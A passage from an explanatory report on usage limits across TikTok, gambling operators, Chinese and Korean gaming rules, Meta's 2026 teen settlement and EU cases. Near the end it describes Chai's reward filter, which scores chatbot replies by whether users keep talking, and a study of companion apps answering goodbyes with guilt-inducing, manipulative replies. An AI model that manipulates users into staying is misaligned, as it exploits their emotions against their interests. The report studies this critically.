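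The 16% figure is more reliable than the 31% estimate because the experiment measured it directly. The 31% depends on assumptions about how habits fade. If habits were the only factor, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly, perhaps because people lost some motivation.

Neither figure measures what a better limit would do for teenagers on TikTok. The participants were adult volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and TikTok was not among the six apps. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report similar effects among participants under 30 but say that their data cannot show whether the same is true of those under 18. They suspect that teenagers may have little desire for such tools. They also expect that the limits would have had less effect if the surveys had not guided people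 through setting them.

The brief suggests some reasons for the gap between 16% and 1.4%. Participants chose their own limits in advance, and most could not override a limit immediately. The limits built into Apple and Google phones mostly allow an immediate override, as TikTok's passcode does. Even a short wait may help if the temptation passes quickly, but the published results do not yet separate the effect of the delay from the effect of choosing the limit.

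### Why weak features can last

A company has little reason to remove a feature that barely affects its core metrics. If Zhu really did make approval depend on those metrics, TikTok could launch its prompt only because the prompt was weak. A firm that screens its welfare features this way will end up with features that last for years, because it has already rejected the ones it would later have been tempted to remove.

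An optional time limit can also be useful to the company even if it doesn't save users any time. Haurek cited TikTok's default limits when he defended the company's safety record. TikTok also shows videos that encourage people to take a break. According to the Kentucky documents, an executive called these videos a useful talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

Instagram's tools show that a feature can remain available while having less effect. Instagram offered a daily time limit in both 2021 and 2022, but the shortest limit users could set tripled in between, a change that someone checking only whether the feature existed would have missed. Instagram could also keep the option to hide like counts indefinitely with fewer than 1% of users turning it on.

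A long-lived feature is weak evidence of a credible commitment, because a firm that cared only about engagement would keep a time limit that barely reduced it just as readily as a firm that cared about its users. Facebook's reduction in viral videos lowered time spent by about 5%, more than three times the percentage reduction from TikTok's prompt, but Facebook did not stick to it.

Outsiders need to know how much a feature reduces use as well as how long it has existed. The same applies to ChatGPT's break reminders. The best evidence is an A/B test, which the firm would need to repeat as the product changes. TikTok apparently ran such a test before releasing its prompt, but the public learned the result only because Kentucky failed to redact it properly.

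## Limits on play in gambling and video games

Gambling companies and game publishers have had limits on use for longer than social media companies have, and governments have made some of those limits compulsory. Researchers have studied several of these limits using customers' account records, so the evidence depends less on leaked documents.

### Limits that gamblers set themselves

A deposit limit caps how much money a customer can pay into a gambling account over a day, a week or a month. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) describes how these limits worked at Paf, an online operator from Finland's Åland Islands. Customers could lower a limit immediately, but an increase or removal took seven days to take effect. Paf refused any deposit above the limit but gave the customer a link to change the limit. Self-exclusion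 is stricter, because customers block themselves from gambling with the company altogether. French law requires online operators to offer a seven-day exclusion, according to *Online gambling's moderators* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2015).

Few customers use deposit limits when they have to look for them. Ivanova and colleagues cite an older study of a betting site where 567 of 47,134 users (1.2%) had set one. Surveys give higher figures, such as 9% of 6,425 British gamblers. Some operators also impose their own limits, but these can be so high that few customers reach them. Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008), in *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*, found that only 160 of about 47,000 customers of the betting company bwin exceeded its deposit limits in two years.

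Prompts can get many more people to set a limit. Ivanova and colleagues followed 4,328 new Paf customers who mainly played online slot machines. Paf had randomly assigned them to see a prompt at one of three times or no prompt. Of those prompted at registration, 45% set a limit, compared with 39% of those prompted just before their first deposit, 22% of those prompted just after it and 6.5% of those who saw no prompt. Yet over 90 days the prompted customers lost about as much money as the others.

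Customers could choose any amount, and between 29% and 41% of those who set a limit raised or removed it within the 90 days. The researchers suspect that the people who most needed a limit set none, set one too high to matter, or removed it. The prompts did not measurably reduce losses among the most active tenth of customers either, but that group had only about 420 people, too few to rule out a useful effect. Paf funded Ivanova's doctoral position, so a result that reflects poorly on Paf's tool is easier to trust.

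In a second trial, few people set limits even when encouraged to. Heirene and Gainsbury, in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, studied 26,560 regular customers of four Australian betting sites in October 2019. Of the 22,743 who received messages about deposit limits, 161 (0.71%) set one within five days, compared with three of the 3,817 (0.08%) who received no message. Customers who received a message were about nine times as likely to set a limit, but more than 99% of them still didn't. They were hard to persuade because Australian rules had already made them choose whether to set a limit, and they had declined.

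The few who did set a limit then bet less than similar customers who did not. *The effects of voluntary deposit limit-setting on long-term online gambling expenditure* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2020) likewise reports that the heaviest gamblers who had set limits were gambling significantly less a year later. But neither comparison was randomized, and people who set a limit may have already decided to cut back, so the Paf trial is better evidence of what a prompt achieves. It does not show what happens when customers cannot decline or remove a limit. Norway is the best-documented case of that.

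### Norsk Tipping's loss limit

Norsk Tipping, a state-owned company, has a monopoly on most gambling in Norway and gives its profits to good causes. In May 2016 it announced that the culture ministry had approved a limit on losses across all the company's games, because fast online games were putting noticeably more players at risk than the old lotteries had (Norsk Tipping, 2016). From October 2, no customer could lose more than 20,000 kroner a month, about €1,700 at 2024 exchange rates. Anyone who wanted to play the riskier games also had to choose a personal limit at or below that amount.

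A year later, the company's head of responsible gambling reported that the limit had cost nearly NOK 150 million (Hoffmann, 2017, *Totalgrensen ett år etter*). The company and its owner had expected to lose NOK 110–150 million a year. Half a million customers had set personal limits, which averaged NOK 4,800 a month. Only about 1,000 customers a month came near the NOK 20,000 cap, but 80% of them were gambling in ways the company classed as risky. Hoffmann explained that the company had wanted a cap low enough to limit the damage but high enough not to drive heavy players to foreign sites.

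The effect on heavy losses is less clear than the effect on revenue. Norsk Tipping's *Totalgrensen* (2016) reports that high-risk players' share of its net income fell each week in the first month. Norway's gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet, cites research in which the heaviest players lost less after the cap. But its *Rapport til Norsk Tippings generalforsamling 2020* (2020) reports that the number of people losing more than NOK 10,000 a month had stayed roughly stable since 2016. In May 2020, a national survey showed a considerable increase in gambling addiction.

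Norsk Tipping responded by halving, in two steps, its existing separate cap of NOK 10,000 for online casino, bingo and digital scratch cards (Norsk Tipping, 2021). It also introduced a compulsory 15-minute break after an hour of continuous play. Later it moved to lower the loss limit for younger players (SBC News, *Norsk Tipping to lower loss limit on under 24 accounts*, 2025), but kept the general cap at NOK 20,000 for everyone aged 25 and over.

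| From | Maximum loss per month |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | NOK 20,000 across all games |
| December 2020 | NOK 7,500 on online casino, bingo and digital scratch cards |
| September 2021 | NOK 5,000 on the same games |
| 2023 | NOK 2,000 for the youngest adults |
| February 2025 | A reduced limit for players aged 20 to 24 |

The company estimated that the cuts of 2020 and 2021 would together reduce its customers' losses by NOK 250 to 300 million a year. It warned that the reduction could be larger if players moved to unregulated sites, so the lost revenue shows that the company made a sacrifice but doesn't show that Norwegians gambled less.

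Later figures are mixed. Lotteritilsynet's *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2024) notes that the next national survey found a marked fall in gambling problems. Lotteritilsynet's 2026 report of the same title shows that the average loss per player in Norsk Tipping's online casino was also falling in 2025. But about 5,100 people a month still lost more than NOK 10,000 across the company's games, and the online casino had 400,000 players, twice as many as around 2020. The caps restrained what Meta called depth in its chatbot tests, but breadth kept growing.

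### Did players move to foreign sites?

Hoffmann wrote that nine in ten players told Norsk Tipping they stopped when they reached their limit and waited for the next month. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports a survey of 2,352 of the company's customers by Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths, which also found that very few went on to gamble elsewhere. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and customers who had left the company for good would have been hard to reach.

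The regulator's market estimates are consistent with this, at least until 2024. It estimated that foreign sites took NOK 2 billion in 2018 and NOK 1.85 billion in 2019. Lotteritilsynet's *Norske pengespel 2024* (2025) puts the figure for 2024 at between NOK 1.1 billion and NOK 1.5 billion, and estimates that the foreign share of the games where Norwegian and foreign companies compete fell from a third to a quarter in a year. The 2025 estimate rose to between NOK 1.7 billion and NOK 2 billion, but it used different sources, so the regulator did not conclude that the market had grown. The share of Norwegian gamblers who used unlicensed foreign companies fell from 3.8% to 2.6% that year, according to Focus Gaming News' *Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore gambling*.

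Most players seem to have stayed, but those in the most trouble may not have. First-time calls to Norway's gambling helpline rose by 44% in 2025. In 422 of those calls, online casino games were the main or only problem. Of these callers, 273 mentioned only foreign operators and 15 only Norsk Tipping. Nobody knows how many of the 273 turned to foreign operators because of a limit at home.

To keep players from leaving for foreign sites, Norway also bars banks from handling payments to unlicensed operators, blocks their websites and bans their advertising. Without those measures, its loss limit might have led many more players to leave.

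### What state ownership and monopoly contributed

Hoffmann said that the company could afford such a costly measure only because the state had given it a clear mandate to sell gambling without harming people. A commercial operator's owners want the money. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* warns that hard limits would threaten the survival of regulated operators if the customers affected provided a large part of their revenue. Norsk Tipping also telephones its heaviest spenders to encourage them to think about their gambling. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* reports a randomized trial of these calls with 1,003 people in each group. Those assigned to a call cut their expected losses by 30% over 12 months, against 7% for those not contacted, a result that a listed company's shareholders would probably not welcome.

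A monopoly also made it easier to limit a player's total gambling, because one company could count nearly all of it that was legal. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma et al., 2025) compared 30 European countries and found limits that applied across the whole market in only three. Finland and Norway had monopolies, but Germany had dozens of licensed operators. Germany's gambling authority uses a central register to limit each customer's deposits across all of them, normally to €1,000 a month. Competing companies can therefore share a limit if a public body keeps track of the total.

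State ownership did not make Norsk Tipping reliable, however. Some of the discipline came instead from a regulator that could see the company's faults and fine it. For four months in 2024, a fault prevented people using the company's iPhone and iPad app from excluding themselves, and the regulator fined it NOK 36 million. In November 2025, after the regulator criticized its pause and exclusion buttons, the company made them easier to find. Exclusions from all games then rose by 200%. The company also has a reason to hold back on such measures, since it is supposed to be attractive enough to draw players away from foreign casinos.

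Compulsory limits can outlast voluntary ones. Around a third of Paf customers who set limits loosened or dropped them within three months, whereas Norway's NOK 20,000 cap was still in force eight years after its launch and had become part of the national gambling regulations. Norsk Tipping's stricter policies are less secure. In 2024 the legal maximum for monthly online casino losses was NOK 7,500, so that rule would not stop the company from raising its own limit, which it had cut to NOK 5,000 in 2021.

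### China's playing-time rules

China required game companies to install anti-addiction systems and check players' real names years before it limited minors' playing time nationwide. From November 2019, companies could let people under 18 play online games for no more than 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. The legal maximum in an ordinary week fell from ten and a half hours to three.

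*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the 2019 rule with records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The data covered 7 billion hours of play by 2.4 billion player profiles (more than China's population) in the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after it. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. In an average week, the share of profiles with heavy play rose from 0.77% before the rule to 0.88% after it. The odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high as before, well short of the doubling the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Belgium, Russia and Sweden had larger increases over the same weeks without any such rule, so the rise is probably noise. Average play did not fall after the 2021 rule either.

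Zendle and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data support this less strongly than they first appear to, because Unity does not record players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, said that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time in its games in September 2020. If minors had made up 6.4% of the heavy players in Unity's data and every one of them had stopped, the share of heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%. A rise in heavy play among adults could easily have hidden that drop. Minors' share may have been higher before the rule, since Tencent's figure dates from ten months after the rule began. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that the rule reduced heavy play overall, but much less reason to conclude that it failed among minors.

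Evasion could have cancelled the rule's effect. A child could log in with a parent's account or use software that hides the player's location. Large companies such as Tencent said they complied, but Unity's records cover many small developers, who may have ignored the rule or been unable to check ages. Children could then have moved from the big games to the small ones, much as teenagers can switch social apps. The researchers found no surge in new accounts, with weekly installations falling from about 127 million to 119 million. That does not rule out borrowed accounts, which need no new installation.

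### South Korea's ban and its repeal

From 2011, South Korea required online game companies to shut out anyone under 16 from midnight to 6 a.m., and the system cut the connection at midnight, as *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan* describes. The press called it the Cinderella law. Zendle and colleagues cite one analysis, based on players' own reports, which suggested that the ban did not reduce playing time. This is weak evidence, because people are poor at estimating how long they play. But the law also didn't limit total playing time, so children could have made up the lost hours by playing more in the evening.

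South Korea repealed the ban in 2021, after ten years. Governments can also weaken a limit without repealing it. Finland's monopoly caps losses on fast online games at €2,000 a month, but the country plans to open its online market to competing companies in July 2027. Marionneau and colleagues expected the reform to lead to separate limits at each company. Someone with accounts at five companies could then have five limits, without any company having broken a promise.

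A change in the law still gives people more warning than a change in a company's policy. Finland's gamblers have had years of notice, while Facebook confirmed that it had lowered the weight of its news-quality score only after doing so.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

Gambling regulators can limit how much money players lose, which is close to the harm itself because losing money is bad for players even when they enjoy the game. A long conversation with a general-purpose chatbot can be good or bad for the user, and a daily cap on use would cut off both kinds. The comparison with gambling works better for chatbots sold as companions, because conversation length is closer to what the company is selling.

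Gambling operators also earn money differently from chatbot developers that charge a flat monthly fee. A gambler's loss is the operator's income, so Norsk Tipping's loss limit was bound to reduce its revenue. A cap on messages can save the chatbot developer money, so outsiders would learn little from it about the developer's willingness to give up revenue.

Enforcement would be harder too. Norway identifies online gamblers and can block payments to foreign sites, but many chatbots are free, and people can run some models on their own computers. A shared register like Germany's would have to track each person across all of these services, and many people would find that record of their private use worse than the problem.

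Most importantly, AI developers have promised not to build their products to maximize engagement, and a limit on use does not test whether they keep that promise. A developer could cap conversations at an hour a day and still train its model to make users want the full hour every day. Norsk Tipping's online casino doubled its number of players while strict loss limits were in force.

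## Limits that a court or regulator can enforce

Norway and Germany set gambling limits that no company can lift by itself. On August 26, 2026, a federal judge in Oakland, California, put Meta under limits of this kind by entering a consent judgment, a settlement that a court adopts as its own order. The judgment restricts how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. Meta agreed to it with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

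### How Meta came to settle

The states began investigating Meta in 2021, and 29 attorneys general sued in 2023, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026). They alleged that the company had designed features that encouraged compulsive use among children, misled the public about the risks and collected data from children under 13. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing when it settled.

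TikTok and Snap settled just before the first trial over young users' mental health in January 2026, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants (Atkins, 2026, *TikTok Cuts Deal As 1st Social Media Bellwether Trial Begins*). In early August, New Mexico won a judgment of nearly $1 billion in a separate suit against Meta, according to the privacy group EPIC. The trial of claims against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in Oakland on August 18. The states argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta settled the day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, started to testify, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

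EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on internal research that Meta had to hand over for the lawsuit. The public had learned about Facebook's earlier decisions from leaks and from employees who talked, but those disclosures gave no one the power to demand a change.

### What teenagers and parents can change

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) goes through the agreement clause by clause. Teenagers can choose some of the settings themselves, while others need a parent's approval.

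| Feature | What Meta must do | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Stop access after two hours on Facebook and Instagram combined | Teenagers can make it stricter; only a supervising parent can loosen it |
| Like counts | Hide them on all posts | Only a supervising parent |
| School hours | Mute push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays during the school year | A supervising parent |
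| Chronological feed | Offer it in place of the personalized feed | Teenagers, unless a parent has fixed the setting |
| Autoplay | Let users turn it off | Teenagers, unless a parent has fixed the setting |

By default, Meta must also block teenagers from both apps between midnight and 6 a.m. and stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. It must show a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use and a "productive pause" (the agreement's term) after 60 and 90 minutes in a day.

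Years earlier, Instagram employees allegedly recommended hiding like counts by default. Teenagers now need a parent to bring the counts back, so the share who leave them hidden should be much higher than the 35% of users in the company's old figures.

The daily limit is also much stricter than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which teenagers can get past with a passcode. All of a teenager's accounts share the two hours, including those Meta links through phone numbers, email addresses or device identifiers. When the time runs out, Meta is not allowed to suggest switching to its other app, opening messages or watching a long video.

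However, time spent messaging or watching videos of at least 22 minutes doesn't count towards the two hours. Two hours may also be more than the average teenager spends on Facebook and Instagram. Kentucky's complaint put teenagers' average use of TikTok at 108.5 minutes a day. If their use of Facebook and Instagram is similar, the limit will mainly affect heavier users, who are probably the teenagers it should affect most.

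These protections don't apply to a teenager whom Meta mistakes for an adult, so the agreement limits how often its age checks can make that mistake. Within a year, Meta must check or estimate the age of every user in the participating states. If Meta uses a commercial method, it may mistake at most 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17 for adults. If it builds its own method, the limits are 7% and 14% at first, then 5% and 10% after two years. A new user whose age Meta has not assessed within 14 days gets the teenage settings.

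The agreement took effect on August 27, 2026. Meta has until late December to introduce the pauses and the chronological feed, and until about February 2027 to introduce the main time limits, so there is no evidence yet of how much teenagers' use will fall. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says that most of the terms last ten years. But the two-hour limit and the midnight block last only five, so they should expire by early 2032 unless Meta's rivals accept similar limits.

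### Who can hold Meta to it

The agreement makes these restrictions legally binding instead of leaving them to company policy, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) points out. If Meta breaks a term, the states can return to court without first proving that Facebook and Instagram harm children. A court can order a company to comply with a consent judgment and fine it for contempt if it refuses. Meta cannot lift the daily limit on its own, the way Facebook lowered the weight of its news-quality score in 2020.

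An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on the choice of auditor. The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

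Every year, Meta must give the auditor data on how well it detects teenagers with several accounts and how the pauses perform among teenagers who average more than 60 or 90 minutes a day. TikTok allegedly had results of this kind for its own prompt, but the public saw them only by accident. The public may not see Meta's results, because the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents therefore won't be able to judge for themselves how safe the apps are.

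Meta could also comply fully with some terms without much effect on anyone. If the pauses don't work, Meta must assess them and consider changes, but the agreement presumes that it has complied if it documents why it declined to make any. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted "effectiveness obligations" that would require measurably better results. Such an obligation is less necessary for the daily limit than for the pauses, because the limit stops access instead of prompting teenagers to reconsider.

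The billions of dollars that Meta is guaranteed to pay do little to enforce these limits, because Meta owes that money whether or not it complies. The deterrent is what a court might do later if the auditor notices a breach and the states act on it.

### The payment that depends on rivals

Part of the settlement is a conditional commitment, a promise whose terms depend on rivals accepting the same restriction. Published totals for the money range from $17 billion to $18 billion. The figures below come from the agreement, and PPC Land added them up.

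| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed annual instalments | $11.66 billion |
| States' legal and investigation costs | $0.08 billion |
| Older claims over users' private data | $0.46 billion |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.19 billion** |
| Ten instalments that depend on rivals | $5.02 billion |
| **Maximum** | **$17.21 billion** |

Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion is guaranteed and $5.3 billion depends on rivals. Its figures probably include Texas, which made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion.

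For a state to receive the conditional money, Snap, TikTok and YouTube must all come under equivalent limits on daily and night-time use. The limits can come from an agreement with the state, a new law, or a voluntary commitment certified by an independent auditor. All three companies must also accept age checks and at least five years of audits. Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the state at least as much as Meta's conditional payment to it, though the states can also meet this condition as a group. Snap is far too small for this condition to apply, which presumably explains why Meta's announcement names only YouTube and TikTok.

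California, for example, is guaranteed about $154 million a year from Meta, or $1.54 billion over the decade. Meta would owe it another $662 million only if a condition involving its rivals is met. Under the first version of that condition, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, must each owe California at least $662 million as well. Meeting the condition would therefore bring the state about $2 billion, only a third of it from Meta. If the condition is never met, Meta keeps its $662 million.

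Meta would also have to limit each app to 60 minutes a day within the existing two-hour total, and extend the night-time block to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. A teenager who spends 110 minutes a day on Instagram and none on Facebook would lose 50 minutes, while one who spends 55 minutes on each would lose nothing. These stricter terms could apply at any time in the ten years after August 2026, but only while the rivals remain bound.

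Under the settlement, Meta accepts a looser limit on its own and a stricter one only when its main competitors do the same. This condition addresses Meta's argument that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". The experiment by Allcott and colleagues partly supports that argument, because other apps took up much of the time saved.

The clause also covers future competitors. If a new app reaches 5 million American teenagers a month and they use it for an average of 30 minutes a day for four months, Meta's stricter terms stop applying unless the app accepts the limits too. But the clause excludes AI chatbots, so teenagers could move from Instagram to a companion chatbot in large numbers and Meta would still be bound by the stricter terms.

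The conditional payments would cost Meta about $500 million a year, roughly 0.2% of its advertising revenue at its mid-2026 rate. Limits on TikTok and YouTube could easily be worth more than that to Meta, although its own stricter limits would also cost it some revenue. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, observe that the settlement's structure could benefit Meta by pushing its rivals to accept the same rules while leaving its recommendation business largely intact.

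Meta's rivals gain nothing from the clause itself, because while they stay out, Meta has a daily limit that they don't have to match. Their reason to join is the threat of being sued. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) quotes Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, as saying that the states will not be satisfied until they have dealt with the whole industry. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement offers Google and TikTok a clear way to avoid future state lawsuits, but that they would have to pay about $5.3 billion and make changes to their products that they may not want.

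### What TikTok and YouTube did next

On the day of the settlement, Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same measures. Neither answered requests for comment from Fortune (2026).

About a month later, TikTok settled with only Alabama, whose lawsuit had been due for trial in September. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, reports that TikTok will pay the state $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with the company. She finds the product terms weaker than Meta's, although some of the wording is identical. Her comparison, published in November, does not include a YouTube settlement.

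Meta pays more when its competitors accept limits, while TikTok pays Alabama more when other states settle with TikTok. Whether Alabama receives $183.8 million therefore depends on other states' attorneys general accepting TikTok's deal, which Keller's reading suggests is softer.

If other states accept similarly weak terms, TikTok's obligations may never count as equivalent to Meta's. Meta would then keep the $5 billion, and its limits would stay at two hours. Those limits might even loosen, because according to Bansal and Hendrix, the settlement entitles Meta to the same treatment if a state gives another company better terms on comparable claims. It is unclear whether Alabama's agreement with TikTok has that effect, but the clause gives Meta a reason to look for lenient deals between states and other companies.

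The states' incentives are also a problem. Keller has found no precedent for a corporation paying state officials a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors. An attorney general with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake might be tempted to accept weak limits on TikTok as equivalent to Meta's. Meta would probably object, since it would have to pay.

### The case against the settlement

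The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers the settlement a bad deal for all social media users, not only teenagers. It has long argued that age checks threaten adults' privacy and anonymity, because a company cannot find the teenagers without checking everyone. The agreement requires Meta to delete data it collects only for age checks once it no longer needs the data, which reduces the danger but does not remove it. A system that relied on the birthday a user typed in would be easy to evade.

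The free-speech objection is that the states obtained by agreement what they could not constitutionally have ordered. Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials press a company to restrict speech that the government may not restrict directly. Keller adds that the people affected, including teenagers, had no real chance to challenge it. In the settlement's defence, Meta negotiated for more than two years, could have let the trial continue, and accepted limits on time and design rather than bans on particular opinions. Teenagers also keep access to their messages. But Meta's consent does not resolve the free-speech objection for its users, and Keller thinks the settlements may lead to major First Amendment litigation. If a court struck down the time limits, Meta could stop applying them without breaking its promise.

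Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, considers the agreement weaker than what his own state has obtained. The amounts per resident partly support his view. New Mexico's judgment of nearly $1 billion in its child safety case is more than $400 per resident, compared with about $39 in California's guaranteed payments. But a judgment can be appealed, while Meta has agreed to pay the settlement, and the states that settled avoided the risk of losing at trial.

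Other critics object to what the agreement leaves unchanged. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that the agreement doesn't address infinite scroll. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* says that key features for maximizing engagement stay on by default. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, and Meta must remind them of this option every 90 days, but the history of Instagram's hidden like counts suggests that few people will change a setting themselves.

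Many teenagers may also get around the limit. A determined user could find a way on any platform, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026). J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Tech Policy Press (2026) that the limits and audits could make a difference, but that Meta has a long record of apologizing, paying and moving on. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, puts more trust in the auditor. This time, an auditor can examine Meta's data for five years.

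The settlement's cost is small for a company of Meta's size. Spread over ten years, the maximum payment is about 0.7% of Meta's annual advertising revenue at the mid-2026 rate, and Fortune's headline calls the settlement a 1% tax. But Meta expected to record a charge of about $10 billion in a single quarter, a sixth of the previous quarter's advertising revenue. Swift and Dinzeo note that the settlement is more than three times as large as the tech industry's previous largest regulatory settlement.

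King expects the effects to reach beyond social media, because AI developers now know they won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat children. Several states have since sued OpenAI.

### TikTok's commitments in Europe

The European Union obtained a narrower promise from TikTok much faster. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave adults points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. On April 22, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before offering the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later.

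On August 5, 2024, the Commission accepted TikTok's offer to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and made the commitment legally binding. TikTok also agreed not to launch another programme that would get around the withdrawal. Any breach would automatically violate the Digital Services Act and could lead to a fine.

This commitment is easier to believe than most of those in Meta's settlement because it is precise, has no expiry date and does not depend on what rivals do. If TikTok started paying people in Europe to watch videos again, millions of users would see it, so the Commission would hardly need an auditor. But TikTok gave up little by making the commitment, since the programme was only weeks old when it was suspended and operated in just two countries, and the company kept the recommendation system that people use without being paid.

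The Commission is challenging that system in a separate case, which it opened in February 2024. In preliminary findings two years later, it cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, highly personalized recommendations and the weak screen-time tools. It suggested that TikTok would have to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommendations. These proposals go further than Meta's settlement, which leaves infinite scroll and the personalized feed in place.

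Preliminary findings do not bind TikTok, however. The company has the right to see the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision, and it can offer commitments, as it did over TikTok Lite. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In July 2026 the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta on addictive design. At the mid-2026 rate, 6% of Meta's annual advertising revenue alone would be about $14 billion, more than the total it is certain to pay the American states over ten years.

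## Companion chatbots at Character.AI, Replika and Chai

The clause in Meta's settlement that covers new competitors leaves out AI chatbots, including companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends, partners or characters for ongoing emotional conversation. A promise not to maximize engagement is hardest to keep for these products. People open a companion app for the conversation itself, whereas someone who asks a general assistant to fix a spreadsheet wants the exchange to end. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer use.

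The companies can fairly reply that people don't blame a novelist for writing a book that readers can't put down. They can also point to earlier research, cited by De Freitas and colleagues, in which talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard.

### How Chai turned user behaviour into a reward

In March 2023, two years before OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success, Chai Research published a paper on how to make a chatbot more engaging, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023). Chai's app let people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues considered engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot.

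Paying people to rank thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so the team used 50 million partial conversations from Chai's users. Each ended in a chatbot's reply, with a record of how many messages the user sent afterwards and whether the user asked for a different reply. The team used these records to label replies as engaging or not. In one version, the last two replies before a user stopped scored 0, for not engaging, and all earlier ones scored 1.

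The team then trained a small language model to predict these labels. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, the small model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

The scoring left the chatbot itself unchanged, so a promise not to train a chatbot for engagement would not rule out this method.

Irvine and colleagues measured the average number of messages a user sent per session. In A/B tests, the best filters raised it by up to 70% compared with the same chatbot without a filter. Choosing from eight candidate replies instead of four added about 7%, but it doubled the computation required, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so the team stayed with four.

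A 30-day test with new users compared three versions of the filter.

| What the filter predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would return on day 30 without a filter, about 13% would return with the best one. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points, so the last two filters may not differ in effect. The paper is also an unfinished draft, with an X in place of some results.

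Even so, the filter that rewarded replies only for keeping the conversation going produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. This supports the companies' claim that they do better by pleasing users than by just keeping them talking. It also means a company could stop targeting conversation length and gain retention. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users who came back were better off.

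When a user says goodnight and leaves, these labels mark the chatbot's last replies as failures, however kind they were, while a reply that draws out two more messages counts as a success. A filter trained this way could come to favour replies that make leaving harder, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when people try to leave. In 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. Outsiders can run a test like this without the company's help.

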